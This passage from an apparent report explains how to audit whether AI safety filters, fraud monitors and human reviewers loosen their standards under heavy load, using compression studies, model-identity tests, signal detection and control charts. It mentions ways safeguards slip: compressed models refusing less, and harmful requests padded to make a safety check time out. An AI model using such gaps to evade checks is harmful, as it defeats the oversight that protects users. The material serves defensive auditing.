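An operator short of computing power could also serve a compressed copy of the model, send some requests to a different model, limit the model's reasoning or skip a check. Studies of these measures compare them with the normal setup. They don't establish that any provider uses them when its servers are busy, so the effects below are what could happen if one did.

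The best evidence of a change in refusals comes from compression. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and a 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size of the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or nearly so. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of a one-billion-weight Llama model. That copy's quality score rose, so an operator who checked only quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

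Compression can also make a model stricter. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at spotting harm. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with no more jailbreaks than the original, but when Kaya supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, it continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change. A different 4-bit format had no such effect on Llama or Qwen2.5, so the number of bits does not predict the effect.

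Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts but left the overall rate of harmful replies about the same. An auditor who counted changed labels would have wrongly reported that the standard had shifted.

Servers can also compress the key-value cache, the working memory that holds each conversation so far. Providers have a reason to do this under load because every active user needs a share of that memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) warns that a provider could weaken a model's safety this way without noticing, although a LLaMA model in the paper's tests was almost unaffected.

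If a busy service fell back to another model, the change in refusals would depend on how much the two models differ. In Larsen's tests, Qwen 3 8B fully complied with about 1% of the harmful prompts and Gemma 3 12B with about 7%. If a service built on Qwen sent 30% of its requests to Gemma when busy, full compliance would rise to about 2.8%. A service that fell back from Gemma to the smaller Qwen would become stricter, so an auditor can't assume that a smaller model is more lenient.

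A fallback can be part of the stated standard if the operator announces it. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, which is about companies that resell access to other companies' models. If a relay declares which model it uses during overload, the auditor checks that it uses that model, and only when it said it would.

Requests can also get worse treatment by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. This was a fault, not a policy for busy periods, and the figure does not measure refusals. But if a large provider can miss a change of that size in its own service, customers could easily miss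 a deliberate one.

The effect of less reasoning is harder to predict. A model that thinks longer might recognise a disguised harmful request, or it might realise that an alarming one is harmless. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code's two-stage classifier, which would become much stricter if an operator dropped the reasoning stage to save compute. That may not apply to a chat model, because the instructions for the classifier's quick first stage favour blocking.

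Other staged classifiers could drift the opposite way. Suppose a filter that uses little compute scores every request and sends those above 0.5 to a classifier that uses more, which makes the final decision. If the operator raises the cutoff to 0.7 at busy times, requests that score 0.6 pass with no further check. The threshold moves as it did in the example of the 50 daily reviews, but here the limited resource is computing time instead of reviewers.

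When a safety check times out, the server has to either pass the request or refuse it. Suppose that a filter catches 90% of harmful requests if it finishes, and that the server waits half a second for it. On a quiet day every check finishes, but on a busy day 10% do not. If the server passes unchecked requests, the filter's catch rate falls from 90% to 81%. If the server refuses them, it turns away 10% of harmless requests regardless of their content. The time-outs may not be random. If long requests take longer to check, someone could pad a harmful request to make a time-out more likely. The operator's log should therefore record "timed out" separately from "passed", along with the length of the request and the load at the time.

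### Checking which model answered

A customer who can't see the server's settings can still audit the service by comparing its output with a reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a general method in which the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. If both are the same model, a reply from the service should resemble a reply from the trusted copy about as closely as two replies from the same source resemble each other. The paper measures resemblance by counting the positions where two replies have the same token. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

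With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected changes such as compression 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and the replies from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had released. They did not test whether the differences varied with server load.

The best reference for a load audit may be the same service in a quiet period, because the auditor does not need a copy of the model. A difference between quiet and busy samples points to something that changes over the day. This comparison would miss a cheaper model that the service used all the time, so a trusted copy is still useful as a second reference.

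Miao and colleagues made the test cheaper by using very simple questions, such as asking the model to pick a random number from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each, then compare the frequency of each answer with a stored record of the genuine model's answers. This method distinguished well among 16 recent models, including versions from the same family. A test of 250 requests cost less than five US cents for each of the four models they priced.

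The same approach can estimate how much traffic goes to a known fallback model. If the main model gives a certain answer with probability a, the fallback gives it with probability b, and the service sends a share π of requests to the fallback, the answer should appear with probability

(1 − π)a + πb

Suppose the main model picks 7 in 60% of replies and the fallback picks it in 20%. If 7 appears in 48% of busy-hour replies, the fallback's estimated share of those replies is (60 − 48) / (60 − 20) = 30%. With 250 replies to this one question, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. More questions and more replies would narrow it. Miao and colleagues tested this kind of estimate in simulations that assumed a constant share. Since a real fallback's share would change with load, an auditor should make a separate estimate for each period.

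An auditor who can run a reference copy of the model and see its token probabilities can also use the rank-based test that *DiFR* (2025) describes. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and about 100 from the reference, then ranks the service's reply among them by its probability under the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom across prompts.

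Some tests are too sensitive to use alone under varying load. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which the top two tokens are nearly tied, because even a tiny change in the model alters the answers. They found such prompts for most of the 131 services they tried, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that uses only the replies. But batching also changes the output at near-ties, so an alarm in a busy hour might mean only that the batches were larger. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return with each token, and can detect a single step of additional training. Only 23% of the services it tested through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned those probabilities. The test by Gao and colleagues is less sensitive to small differences in numerical precision, so it is better suited to finding a substituted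 model on a busy server.

None of these tests alone identifies the cause of a difference. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's configuration, such as its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), could set off an alarm even though the model was the same. A dishonest relay might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Mixing the test questions with ordinary requests and rewording them would make this harder, although each new wording needs its own reference sample.

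Harmless questions about numbers also say nothing about refusals, and they would probably pass any safety filter whether or not it was working. The auditor should therefore send the model-identity questions and a fixed set of refusal prompts in the same hours, both quiet and busy:

| Identity test, busy against quiet | Refusal rate, busy against quiet | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | No difference | Larger samples, if a small change would matter |
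| No difference | Different | Time-outs, skipped filters and changed cutoffs |
| Different | No difference | Fallback, compression or new settings, with other kinds of refusal prompt |
| Different | Different | The refusal rate of the suspected substitute, tested separately |

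## Measuring the drift, with worked numbers

An auditor can compare busy periods with quiet ones for any gatekeeper, whether it is a bank's monitor, an intensive care unit or an AI classifier. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the stated standard, including any change it allows at busy times. Decide in advance how to measure load, what counts as busy and how large a change would matter.
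2. Log the load and the settings with each decision.
3. Compare like cases across load levels.
4. Find out whether the threshold moved, accuracy fell or both, and why.
5. Estimate how many people the change affected and who they are.

The first step prevents the auditor from choosing a definition of "busy" that suits the results. In the Californian hospitals, the results depended heavily on that definition.

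The log should record the load at the moment of each decision, such as queue length, the number of reviewers on duty and response time, because a daily average can hide a busy hour. If the gatekeeper uses a language model, the log also needs the model's version and exact instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three programs that write medical notes, in which a second model checked suspected errors. Changing only that model's instruction raised the share of errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outside companies that maintain many models can update them without notice, so an operator may not know that a model has changed. New log entries should never replace old ones, which is what happened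 in the organ records.

### More flags from a looser standard

Suppose a monitor flags cases for human review, and the cases are either severe or mild. Busy periods bring a larger share of severe ones:

| | Quiet | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are severe | 20% | 40% |
| Severe cases flagged | 90% | 75% |
| Mild cases flagged | 10% | 5% |
| All cases flagged | 26% | 33% |
| All cases flagged, at the quiet mix | 26% | 19% |

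The monitor flags more cases when it is busy, so a manager who looked only at the totals would think it had become more cautious. But it flags a smaller share of both severe and mild cases. To remove the effect of the mix, the auditor applies the busy period's flag rates to the quiet period's cases:

0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 5% = 19%

So on the same mix of cases, the share flagged fell from 26% to 19%. With 1,000 cases in each period, the margin of error on this 7-point fall is about 2.5 points.

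This method is called direct standardisation. Indirect standardisation applies the quiet period's flag rates to the busy period's cases. At the quiet standard, the monitor would have flagged 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 10% = 42% of the busy cases, but it flagged 33%. The ratio of actual to expected flags is 0.79, while direct standardisation gives 19/26, or 0.73. The ratios differ because each is based on a different mix of cases.

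For that reason, an auditor shouldn't use indirect ratios to rank several busy periods. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives the example of two equally good hospitals. At both, 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients die, but 40% of the first hospital's patients are high-risk, compared with 30% of the second's. Measured against national death rates, the first has 5% more deaths than expected and the second 12% more.

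Direct standardisation has a weakness too, because it needs some cases of every type in every period. In another of their examples, one hospital treats no children, and its death rates for adults and elderly people are 20% higher than a second hospital's. If the calculation leaves children out without rescaling the other weights, the first hospital's overall rate comes out 20% lower than the second's. Rescaling the weights to add up to one makes it 7% higher, which still understates the difference.

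An audit that sorts cases by language, region, type and severity will soon have empty groups like this. Nicholl and colleagues avoid this by fitting one model to all the data, using it to estimate each case's risk, and standardising across about ten bands of risk instead of hundreds of types. An auditor using this method shouldn't measure risk with the live monitor's score, because load may have changed that score.

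None of these methods can correct for a difference that nobody recorded. They rely on an assumption that *A causal inference framework for poststratification* formally states as conditional exchangeability. In a load audit, severe cases from busy periods must be like severe cases from quiet ones in every other way that affects the decision. Suppose the monitor always flags extreme cases and flags 70% of the other severe ones, whatever the load. If extreme cases make up two thirds of severe cases in quiet periods and one sixth in busy periods, the flag rate for severe cases falls from 90% to 75% even though the standard hasn't changed.

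The labels must also mean the same thing in both periods. If hurried staff record severity less carefully, the auditor needs someone to relabel a sample without knowing the load or the monitor's decision. Hiding the decision is worth the effort because seeing it could bias the new labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

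### Did the threshold move, or did accuracy fall?

In the next example, a monitor catches 84% of bad items in quiet periods and 69% in busy ones. It may need more evidence before it flags an item in busy periods, or it may have become worse at telling bad items from harmless ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* why an auditor can't tell which from the catch rate alone and also needs the false-alarm rate.

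Signal detection theory supplies the method. It assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence, and that the reviewer or software flags the item if the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Bad items produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The measure c gives the position of the criterion, with zero halfway between the averages and higher values for a monitor that flags less readily. If H is the share of bad items caught and F is the share of harmless items flagged, then

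d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Here are two busy periods with the same catch rate:

| | Bad items caught (H) | False alarms (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0 |
| Busy A | 69% | 7% | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Busy B | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 |

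For busy period A, z(69%) is 0.50 and z(7%) is −1.48, so d′ is about 1.97, calculated from the unrounded z-scores. Accuracy is almost the same as in the quiet period, but the monitor flags less readily. In busy period B, the criterion hasn't moved, but accuracy has halved.

A and B need different remedies. In A, moving the cutoff back would restore the quiet period's results, if there is capacity to review the extra flags. In B, a lower cutoff could bring the catch rate back to 84%, but only by flagging about half of all harmless items.

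These formulas assume that the evidence varies equally among bad and harmless items, which is often untrue. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this with 31 airport screeners. When they told the screeners to reject bags more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction should have changed only the criterion. One likely reason is that prohibited items vary a lot in how hard they are to find. They recommend also calculating

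d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

where s is the spread of evidence among harmless items divided by the spread among bad ones. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, s was about 0.5.

With that value, d_a is 1.89 in the quiet period, 1.56 in A and 0.94 in B. So A may have lost some accuracy after all. If only the criterion had moved, cutting false alarms to 7% would have left the catch rate at about 77%, not 69%. The assumption therefore affects the conclusion about A but not the one about B. If a software gatekeeper's log contains its scores, an auditor can avoid the assumption by calculating the catch rate and false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff and comparing the whole curve between periods.

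Very low false-alarm rates also make a shift hard to measure. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless items in quiet periods, a test with 200 of them will produce about two false alarms. Either a stricter criterion or chance might reduce that to one or none. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that when false alarms are this rare, a moved criterion looks the same as a loss of accuracy. The auditor needs many more harmless test items, or harder ones that produce more false alarms.

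### Replay tests

A replay test, such as the paired test of refusals in server batches, avoids the problem of case mix because it uses the same items each time. To test a fraud monitor, an auditor could take 500 logged payments, run them once in a quiet period and again in a busy one, and count the decisions that changed.

Suppose that 40 payments lose their flag in the busy run and 15 gain one. If the changes were random, we would expect about equal numbers in each direction, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tests. The net loss is 25 flags, or 5% of the payments. If 28 had lost their flag and 27 had gained one, the system would be just as unstable, but the auditor would have no evidence of a looser standard.

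The test's reliability depends on how closely it reproduces the busy system. Running it on a spare server at night would leave out the queues, time-outs and large batches that might cause the drift. If the monitor has an alert cap, sending items one at a time would leave out their competition for alerts, so the auditor has to replay a whole busy hour or add the test items to a real one. The software version must also stay the same between runs.

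Replays work less well with people, who may remember a case. A hospital can't replay a patient, although it can ask doctors to judge written case histories on busy and quiet days. That would test their judgement but not what happens when no bed is free.

### The clock as a rival explanation

Busy periods tend to fall at certain times, and something else about those times may explain a difference between busy and quiet periods. The night shift may have less experienced staff, or attackers may prefer weekends. With enough data, the auditor can compare a busy Tuesday morning with a quiet one. If load always rises at the same hour, only a deliberate change in load can separate its effect from that of the hour. An operator could, for example, send items at random to a team with a long queue or a team with a short one. Where nobody can assign load at random, the auditor can use instrumental variables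 instead, as in the intensive care studies.

It is still unclear whether AI services get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its average score and together could move it by 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that server load caused the cycles, but they had no measure of it.

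Their evidence for the cycles is also weaker than it looks. They tested nearly 90 possible cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of appearing significant by luck, so about four should have passed by chance. Six passed, and none of those was exactly 24 hours long, though Tschisgale and Wulff argue that a daily cycle that varies over the week would produce the lengths they found.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller test, in which GPT-4.1 repeated one task over five days. It responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but its results were about as good as on weekdays. *GardenBench* (2026) tracked models over two weeks in August 2026 and found that the accuracy of each varied slightly from day to day, without a consistent trend. Random variation could explain that.

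Tschisgale and Wulff's advice is sound even if the cycles they report turn out to be noise. They recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week, ideally every hour, with several repeats each time. An auditor who tests only at convenient times, such as overnight, may never sample the service under heavy load. Recording response times is an easy way to check that the "busy" samples came from a busy service.

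### Seeded cases

Seeded cases test the live system, including its people, under its real load. Airports have used them for years. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) used these images to study 22 screeners at an international airport for four months. The screeners worked for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their catch rate fell over a session when load was high but stayed stable when load was low or average. The analysis accounted for the time of day, the date and differences between screeners.

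Buser and colleagues measured load by the number of images a screener examined per minute, so a screener who chose to hurry would also count as heavily loaded. The number of bags waiting would be a better measure for an audit.

As sessions went on, the screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. That suggests a higher criterion, as in busy period A. But the airport's data didn't show which rejected bags contained something prohibited, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate or rule out a loss of accuracy. An operator can avoid this gap by seeding harmless items as well as prohibited ones, or by recording what each search finds.

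The number of seeded cases needed at each load level is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates in quiet and busy periods. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

so the auditor needs about 200 cases at each level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680.

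These totals are realistic for a whole team but not for one person. The screeners saw an average of 287 seeded images each over the whole study, and only about 15% of images came at high load, which leaves roughly 43 high-load images per person. But pooling screeners' results is risky, because differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as load, session length, date and time of day combined. If weaker screeners work the busy shifts, a pooled test will show drift that isn't there. The auditor should first compare each person's busy and quiet results, then average the differences.

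Reviewers may also recognise the test items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these test images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of them. About 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine had added the weapon to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added it to a bag.

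If reviewers recognise some of the seeded cases as tests, the measured catch rate will be too high and will understate the drift. Suppose they recognise 20% of the seeded cases and always catch those. If their catch rate on the other cases falls from 90% to 80%, the measured rate falls only from 92% to 84%. Using real past cases as tests would help, as would asking reviewers afterwards which items they thought were tests.

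The frequency of seeded cases also matters, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. This is one reason airports add seeded cases. If an operator inserts ten an hour, they make up 10% of the items when 100 arrive and 2.5% when 400 arrive. The catch rate could then fall in busy hours because targets are rarer, even if the extra work has no effect. Seeding a fixed share of the items avoids this.

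### Control charts

Replay tests and seeded cases give a result for one period. A control chart tracks the results over time and flags when they move further than chance would explain. The original type, named after Walter Shewhart, sets limits three standard deviations on either side of the normal level. If a team normally catches 90% of 100 seeded cases a week, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points and the limits are 81% and 99%.

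This works well for a sudden collapse but poorly for a gradual or modest decline. If the true catch rate dropped to 85%, the weekly result would fall below 81% only about one week in ten. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes. To look for a 5-point fall, the auditor could subtract an allowance of 2.5 points from each week's shortfall, keep a running total that never goes below zero, and set the alarm at 12:

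| Week | Caught | Shortfall from 90% | Shortfall minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 84% | 6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 87% | 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 83% | 7 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 85% | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The alarm goes off in week 5, although every result was inside the Shewhart limits.

A lower alarm level catches more real changes but also produces more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing medical risk models, tested this in 48 simulated runs. The most sensitive setting detected the change in 41 runs and gave 59 false alarms. The strictest setting detected it in 38 runs and gave 11 false alarms. Most auditors would probably accept three more missed changes to avoid 48 false alarms.

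For real cases, which vary in difficulty, the chart has to allow for case mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, studied a version that hospitals use to monitor deaths after surgery. Applied to a monitor's misses, it adds this amount to the running total for each bad item:

W = y × ln(Q) − ln(1 − π + Qπ)

Here y is 1 if the monitor misses the item and 0 if it catches it, π is the chance of missing such an item in a quiet period, and Q is the factor increase in the odds of a miss that the auditor wants to detect. If Q is 2, missing an easy item with a 2% chance of a miss adds 0.67, while missing a hard one with a 50% chance adds 0.29. Catching the easy item subtracts 0.02, and catching the hard one subtracts 0.41.

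Case mix can still affect the chart after this adjustment. Wittenberg tried more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in patient mix could almost double the number of false alarms. If the mix is different in busy periods, an alarm level that suits quiet periods may be wrong for busy ones.

Weekly charts can also miss drift that lasts only a few hours a day. If 20% of the seeded cases arrive in busy hours and the catch rate in those hours falls from 90% to 80%, the overall rate falls only to 88%. Separate charts for busy and quiet hours would show the change much sooner. The auditor should also set the baseline from quiet periods alone, since data from busy hours already includes the drift.

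### Outcome and threshold tests

When an auditor can't insert or rerun items, past decisions may be the only evidence. An outcome test can use them to compare how often flagged items turn out to be bad in busy and quiet periods. If flags are right more often in busy periods, the monitor may be flagging only the most obvious cases. Researchers developed the method to look for discrimination between groups of people in lending and policing.

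The success rate depends on all the flagged items, while the threshold concerns only the marginal ones, those that just qualify. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches, and the same numbers fit a monitor. Suppose each quiet-period item has either a 1% or a 50% chance of being bad, and each busy-period item has either a 1% or a 75% chance. If a monitor flags everything above 10% in both periods, 50% of the items it flags in the quiet period will be bad, compared with 75% in the busy one, even though the threshold is the same.

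The earlier example of severe and mild cases has this problem. If severe cases are the ones worth flagging, 69% of flags were right in the quiet period and 91% in the busy one. But the busy period's mix of cases would have raised the figure to 86% even with the quiet period's threshold, so most of the improvement came from the mix. A below-threshold test largely avoids this problem because it uses items close to the cutoff.

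In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose checking the flag rate as well as the share of flags that are right. They prove that if the monitor flags a smaller share of items in busy periods, and a larger share of those flags are right, its threshold must be higher in those periods. The proof assumes that as an item's risk rises, the chance that it came from a busy period either keeps rising or keeps falling. In the example, the flag rate rose from 26% to 33%, so the test is inconclusive, even though standardisation shows that the monitor became less ready to flag.

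The assumption can fail when load coincides with an attack. Suppose a spammer floods a platform with obviously harmless posts to hide a few obviously harmful ones. Both kinds become more common in the busy period, while borderline posts become a smaller share of the total. Although the threshold hasn't moved, the flag rate falls and the success rate rises, just as they would with a higher threshold.

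Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test is meant to solve the problem by estimating the thresholds and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. In Raleigh, police searches of black drivers found illegal items more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so an outcome test would suggest that the police were stricter with white drivers. The threshold test estimated that officers searched black drivers once the chance of finding something reached 6%, and white drivers once it reached 9%, which suggests that they were stricter with black drivers.

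For a load audit, the test would use load levels in place of racial groups and sites in place of police departments. Each combination of site and load level has two observed rates, the flag rate and the success rate, but three unknowns: the average risk, its spread and the threshold. To solve for them, the test assumes that load shifts the average and spread of risk in a similar way at every site. With three load levels and five sites, this gives 30 observed rates and 29 unknowns, which is just enough. The assumption is wrong if an attack hits only one site. Gaebler and Goel also criticise the method as sensitive to the assumed shape of the risk curves, which the data alone can't settle.

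All these tests require the outcomes of some decisions. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a bank may never find out that a payment it passed was criminal. An outcome test requires results only for the flagged items, but the catch rate also depends on the bad items that passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having people review a random sample of unflagged cases.

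Reviewing a sample of passed items can be used to estimate the catch rate, but the sample must be large. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 60 bad items and passes 2,000 items. Reviewers check 200 of the passed items and find four bad ones, which implies about 40 misses in total and a catch rate of 60%. With only four found, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 85%. Seeded cases give a much more precise estimate for the same effort if they resemble real ones.

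### Counting the people affected

Indirect standardisation gives a first estimate of the drift's effect. If 1,000 cases arrive in the busy period, the monitor flags 330 instead of the 420 it would have flagged at the quiet standard. Of the 90 missing flags, 60 are for severe cases, and these are the main harm. The other 30 are for mild cases, and leaving those unflagged may have saved reviewers some unnecessary work.

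The auditor should repeat this calculation for different groups of people, because an average over all cases would hide that busy periods affect some groups more than others. People who can apply only in the evening, or who write in a language with few reviewers, may nearly always face the standard used at busy times.

These totals don't identify anyone, but a replay test can list the individual decisions that change when the busy period's items are run again at low load. In the earlier replay, 40 payments lost their flag and 15 gained one. If random changes were equally likely in both directions, about 15 of the 40 would have changed regardless of load, and the auditor can't tell which. It is usually simpler to have someone examine all 40.

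## Choosing a remedy

An operator that finds load drift can reset a cutoff in seconds, but the reset doesn't give reviewers any more time. Take the monitor with 50 daily reviews again, now with a stated cutoff of 0.95 and arrivals that have doubled to 2,000 a day. If the operator simply enforces 0.95, 100 items qualify and reviewers still reach only 50 of them. The operator has to change the capacity, the amount of work or the stated standard:

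| Remedy | In the example | Who bears the cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add capacity | Pay for 50 more reviews a day | The operator | Load grows faster than hiring |
| Let the queue grow | After 20 working days, a new item waits another 20 | People whose items wait | Items can't wait, or the surge doesn't end |
| Slow or price submissions | Bring arrivals back to 1,000 | Submitters, especially those with little time or money | Submissions are worth more than the price |
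| Narrow the scope | Drop the categories that produce half the flags | People whom those reviews protected | Offenders move into the dropped categories |
| Publish a rule that moves with load | Raise the cutoff to 0.975 on busy days | People harmed by items that score between 0.95 and 0.975 | Nobody can check the trigger, or every day becomes busy |

If reviewers are making more mistakes because they are rushed, the remedy has to give each of them fewer items or more time. Lowering the cutoff alone would make the problem worse.

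### Adding reviewers or letting the queue grow

Hiring keeps both the standard and the speed of decisions, and it works well if the surge is temporary. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions, calculates how long extra capacity lasts if volume keeps rising. If capacity starts at s times the load and the load grows by a share g each year, capacity runs out after

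t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. With twice the capacity needed and 30% annual growth, that is 2.6 years. If the operator also hires steadily, adding 15% of its original capacity each year, it has about 4.7 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% without any hiring would give it 5.0.

The argument depends on load compounding while staff numbers grow linearly. Hiring may keep up where the operator controls the load. Naito's example is a hospital whose fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis.

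An operator may instead try to get more reviews from the same people, but this can bring the drift back in another form. Naito cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Letting the queue grow protects the standard but makes people wait longer. Naito proposes that an office cap its total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. U.S. Bank also capped its alerts, but it never went back to the ones above the cap. A cap on hours keeps reviewers from rushing, but if new work averages more than 100 hours a week, the backlog grows without limit. Some decisions also can't be put off, since a kidney in cold storage can't wait until the next week and parties to a court case have a right to a hearing within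 a reasonable time.

### Charging for review

A gatekeeper short of reviewers can't easily sort submissions by merit, because sorting takes reviewers' time or relies on software that makes mistakes. It can more easily count features of each submission. Naito proposes scoring patent applications on features such as the number of claims, pages and references. The office divides each count by the median for past applications, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together, giving more weight to features that take longer to review. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims and references scores 4. Applicants whose score exceeds a threshold pay for the extra review.

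Patent offices already charge for some of these features. The European Patent Office charges a fee for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth, and the number of claims fell after it introduced excess-claims fees in 2008. But applicants respond to fees partly by moving material to parts of the application that are free. Descriptions have been getting longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length.

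Naito argues against charging money, since a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other applicants. Naito instead proposes requiring verified waiting time from applicants whose scores exceed the threshold. For example, an applicant might wait at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of their score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold would mean a 16-hour wait.

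Naito largely accepts the objection that waiting makes access unequal. Waiting is hardest for people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in low-income countries, while rich applicants can hire others to wait for them. Waiting also would not deter submissions that are worth a lot to the applicant. If an application is worth 10,000 to its owner, an hour of waiting costs 30 and the score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the owner from submitting.

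For these reasons, Naito uses waiting only to show that such a deterrent is possible and does not recommend it. The more practical suggestions are a limit on submissions per verified person and an explicit cap on review time. The preprint site arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month in 2026. But such limits can meet legal resistance. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

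Nobody has tested the full design. In Naito's simulation, which used assumed inputs, overload came a median of three years later with limits and the score combined than with hiring alone. If applicants learned to evade the score within about six years, fewer than half the runs showed the design delaying overload longer than hiring.

A price makes the most sense when the people who pay it can reduce the load. A company could charge its own teams for each human review their AI agents trigger, which would give them a reason to fix an agent that asks too often. It would be much harder to justify charging a patient for arriving on a busy night, or a user for appealing a wrongful removal.

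### Narrowing the scope openly

An operator can also stop doing part of the work and announce the change. Naito notes that in 2025 arXiv's computer science section began requiring peer review before posting survey articles or position papers, because submissions had surged, largely through AI-assisted writing. Some good papers could no longer be posted there, but their authors could know this before submitting them.

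*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight of AI agents to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. An operator might stop reviewing an agent's edits to draft documents, which are easy to undo, while still reviewing every database deletion.

This condition helps the auditor tell an honest change of scope from load drift. If the operator relaxed approvals because the agent had performed well, the performance data should be older than the decision. If only the queue length changed that week, load is the more likely reason.

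This remedy does not work for some duties. U.S. Bank could not have escaped its duty to report suspicious transactions by announcing that it would ignore some of them.

### A review budget for AI agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, proposes a budget for human attention. For each level of risk, the operator sets the largest review load that each reviewer can sustain in a given period. If the load exceeds the budget, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

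Suppose one reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour and three agents produce 20, 15 and 10. The system is then 15 requests an hour over budget. Delaying requests would slow down all three agents' users, pausing the second agent would affect only the people who depend on it, and adding a second reviewer would cost the operator money. None of these choices lets an action run without review, so the budget affects what happens to excess requests by default as well as the workload.

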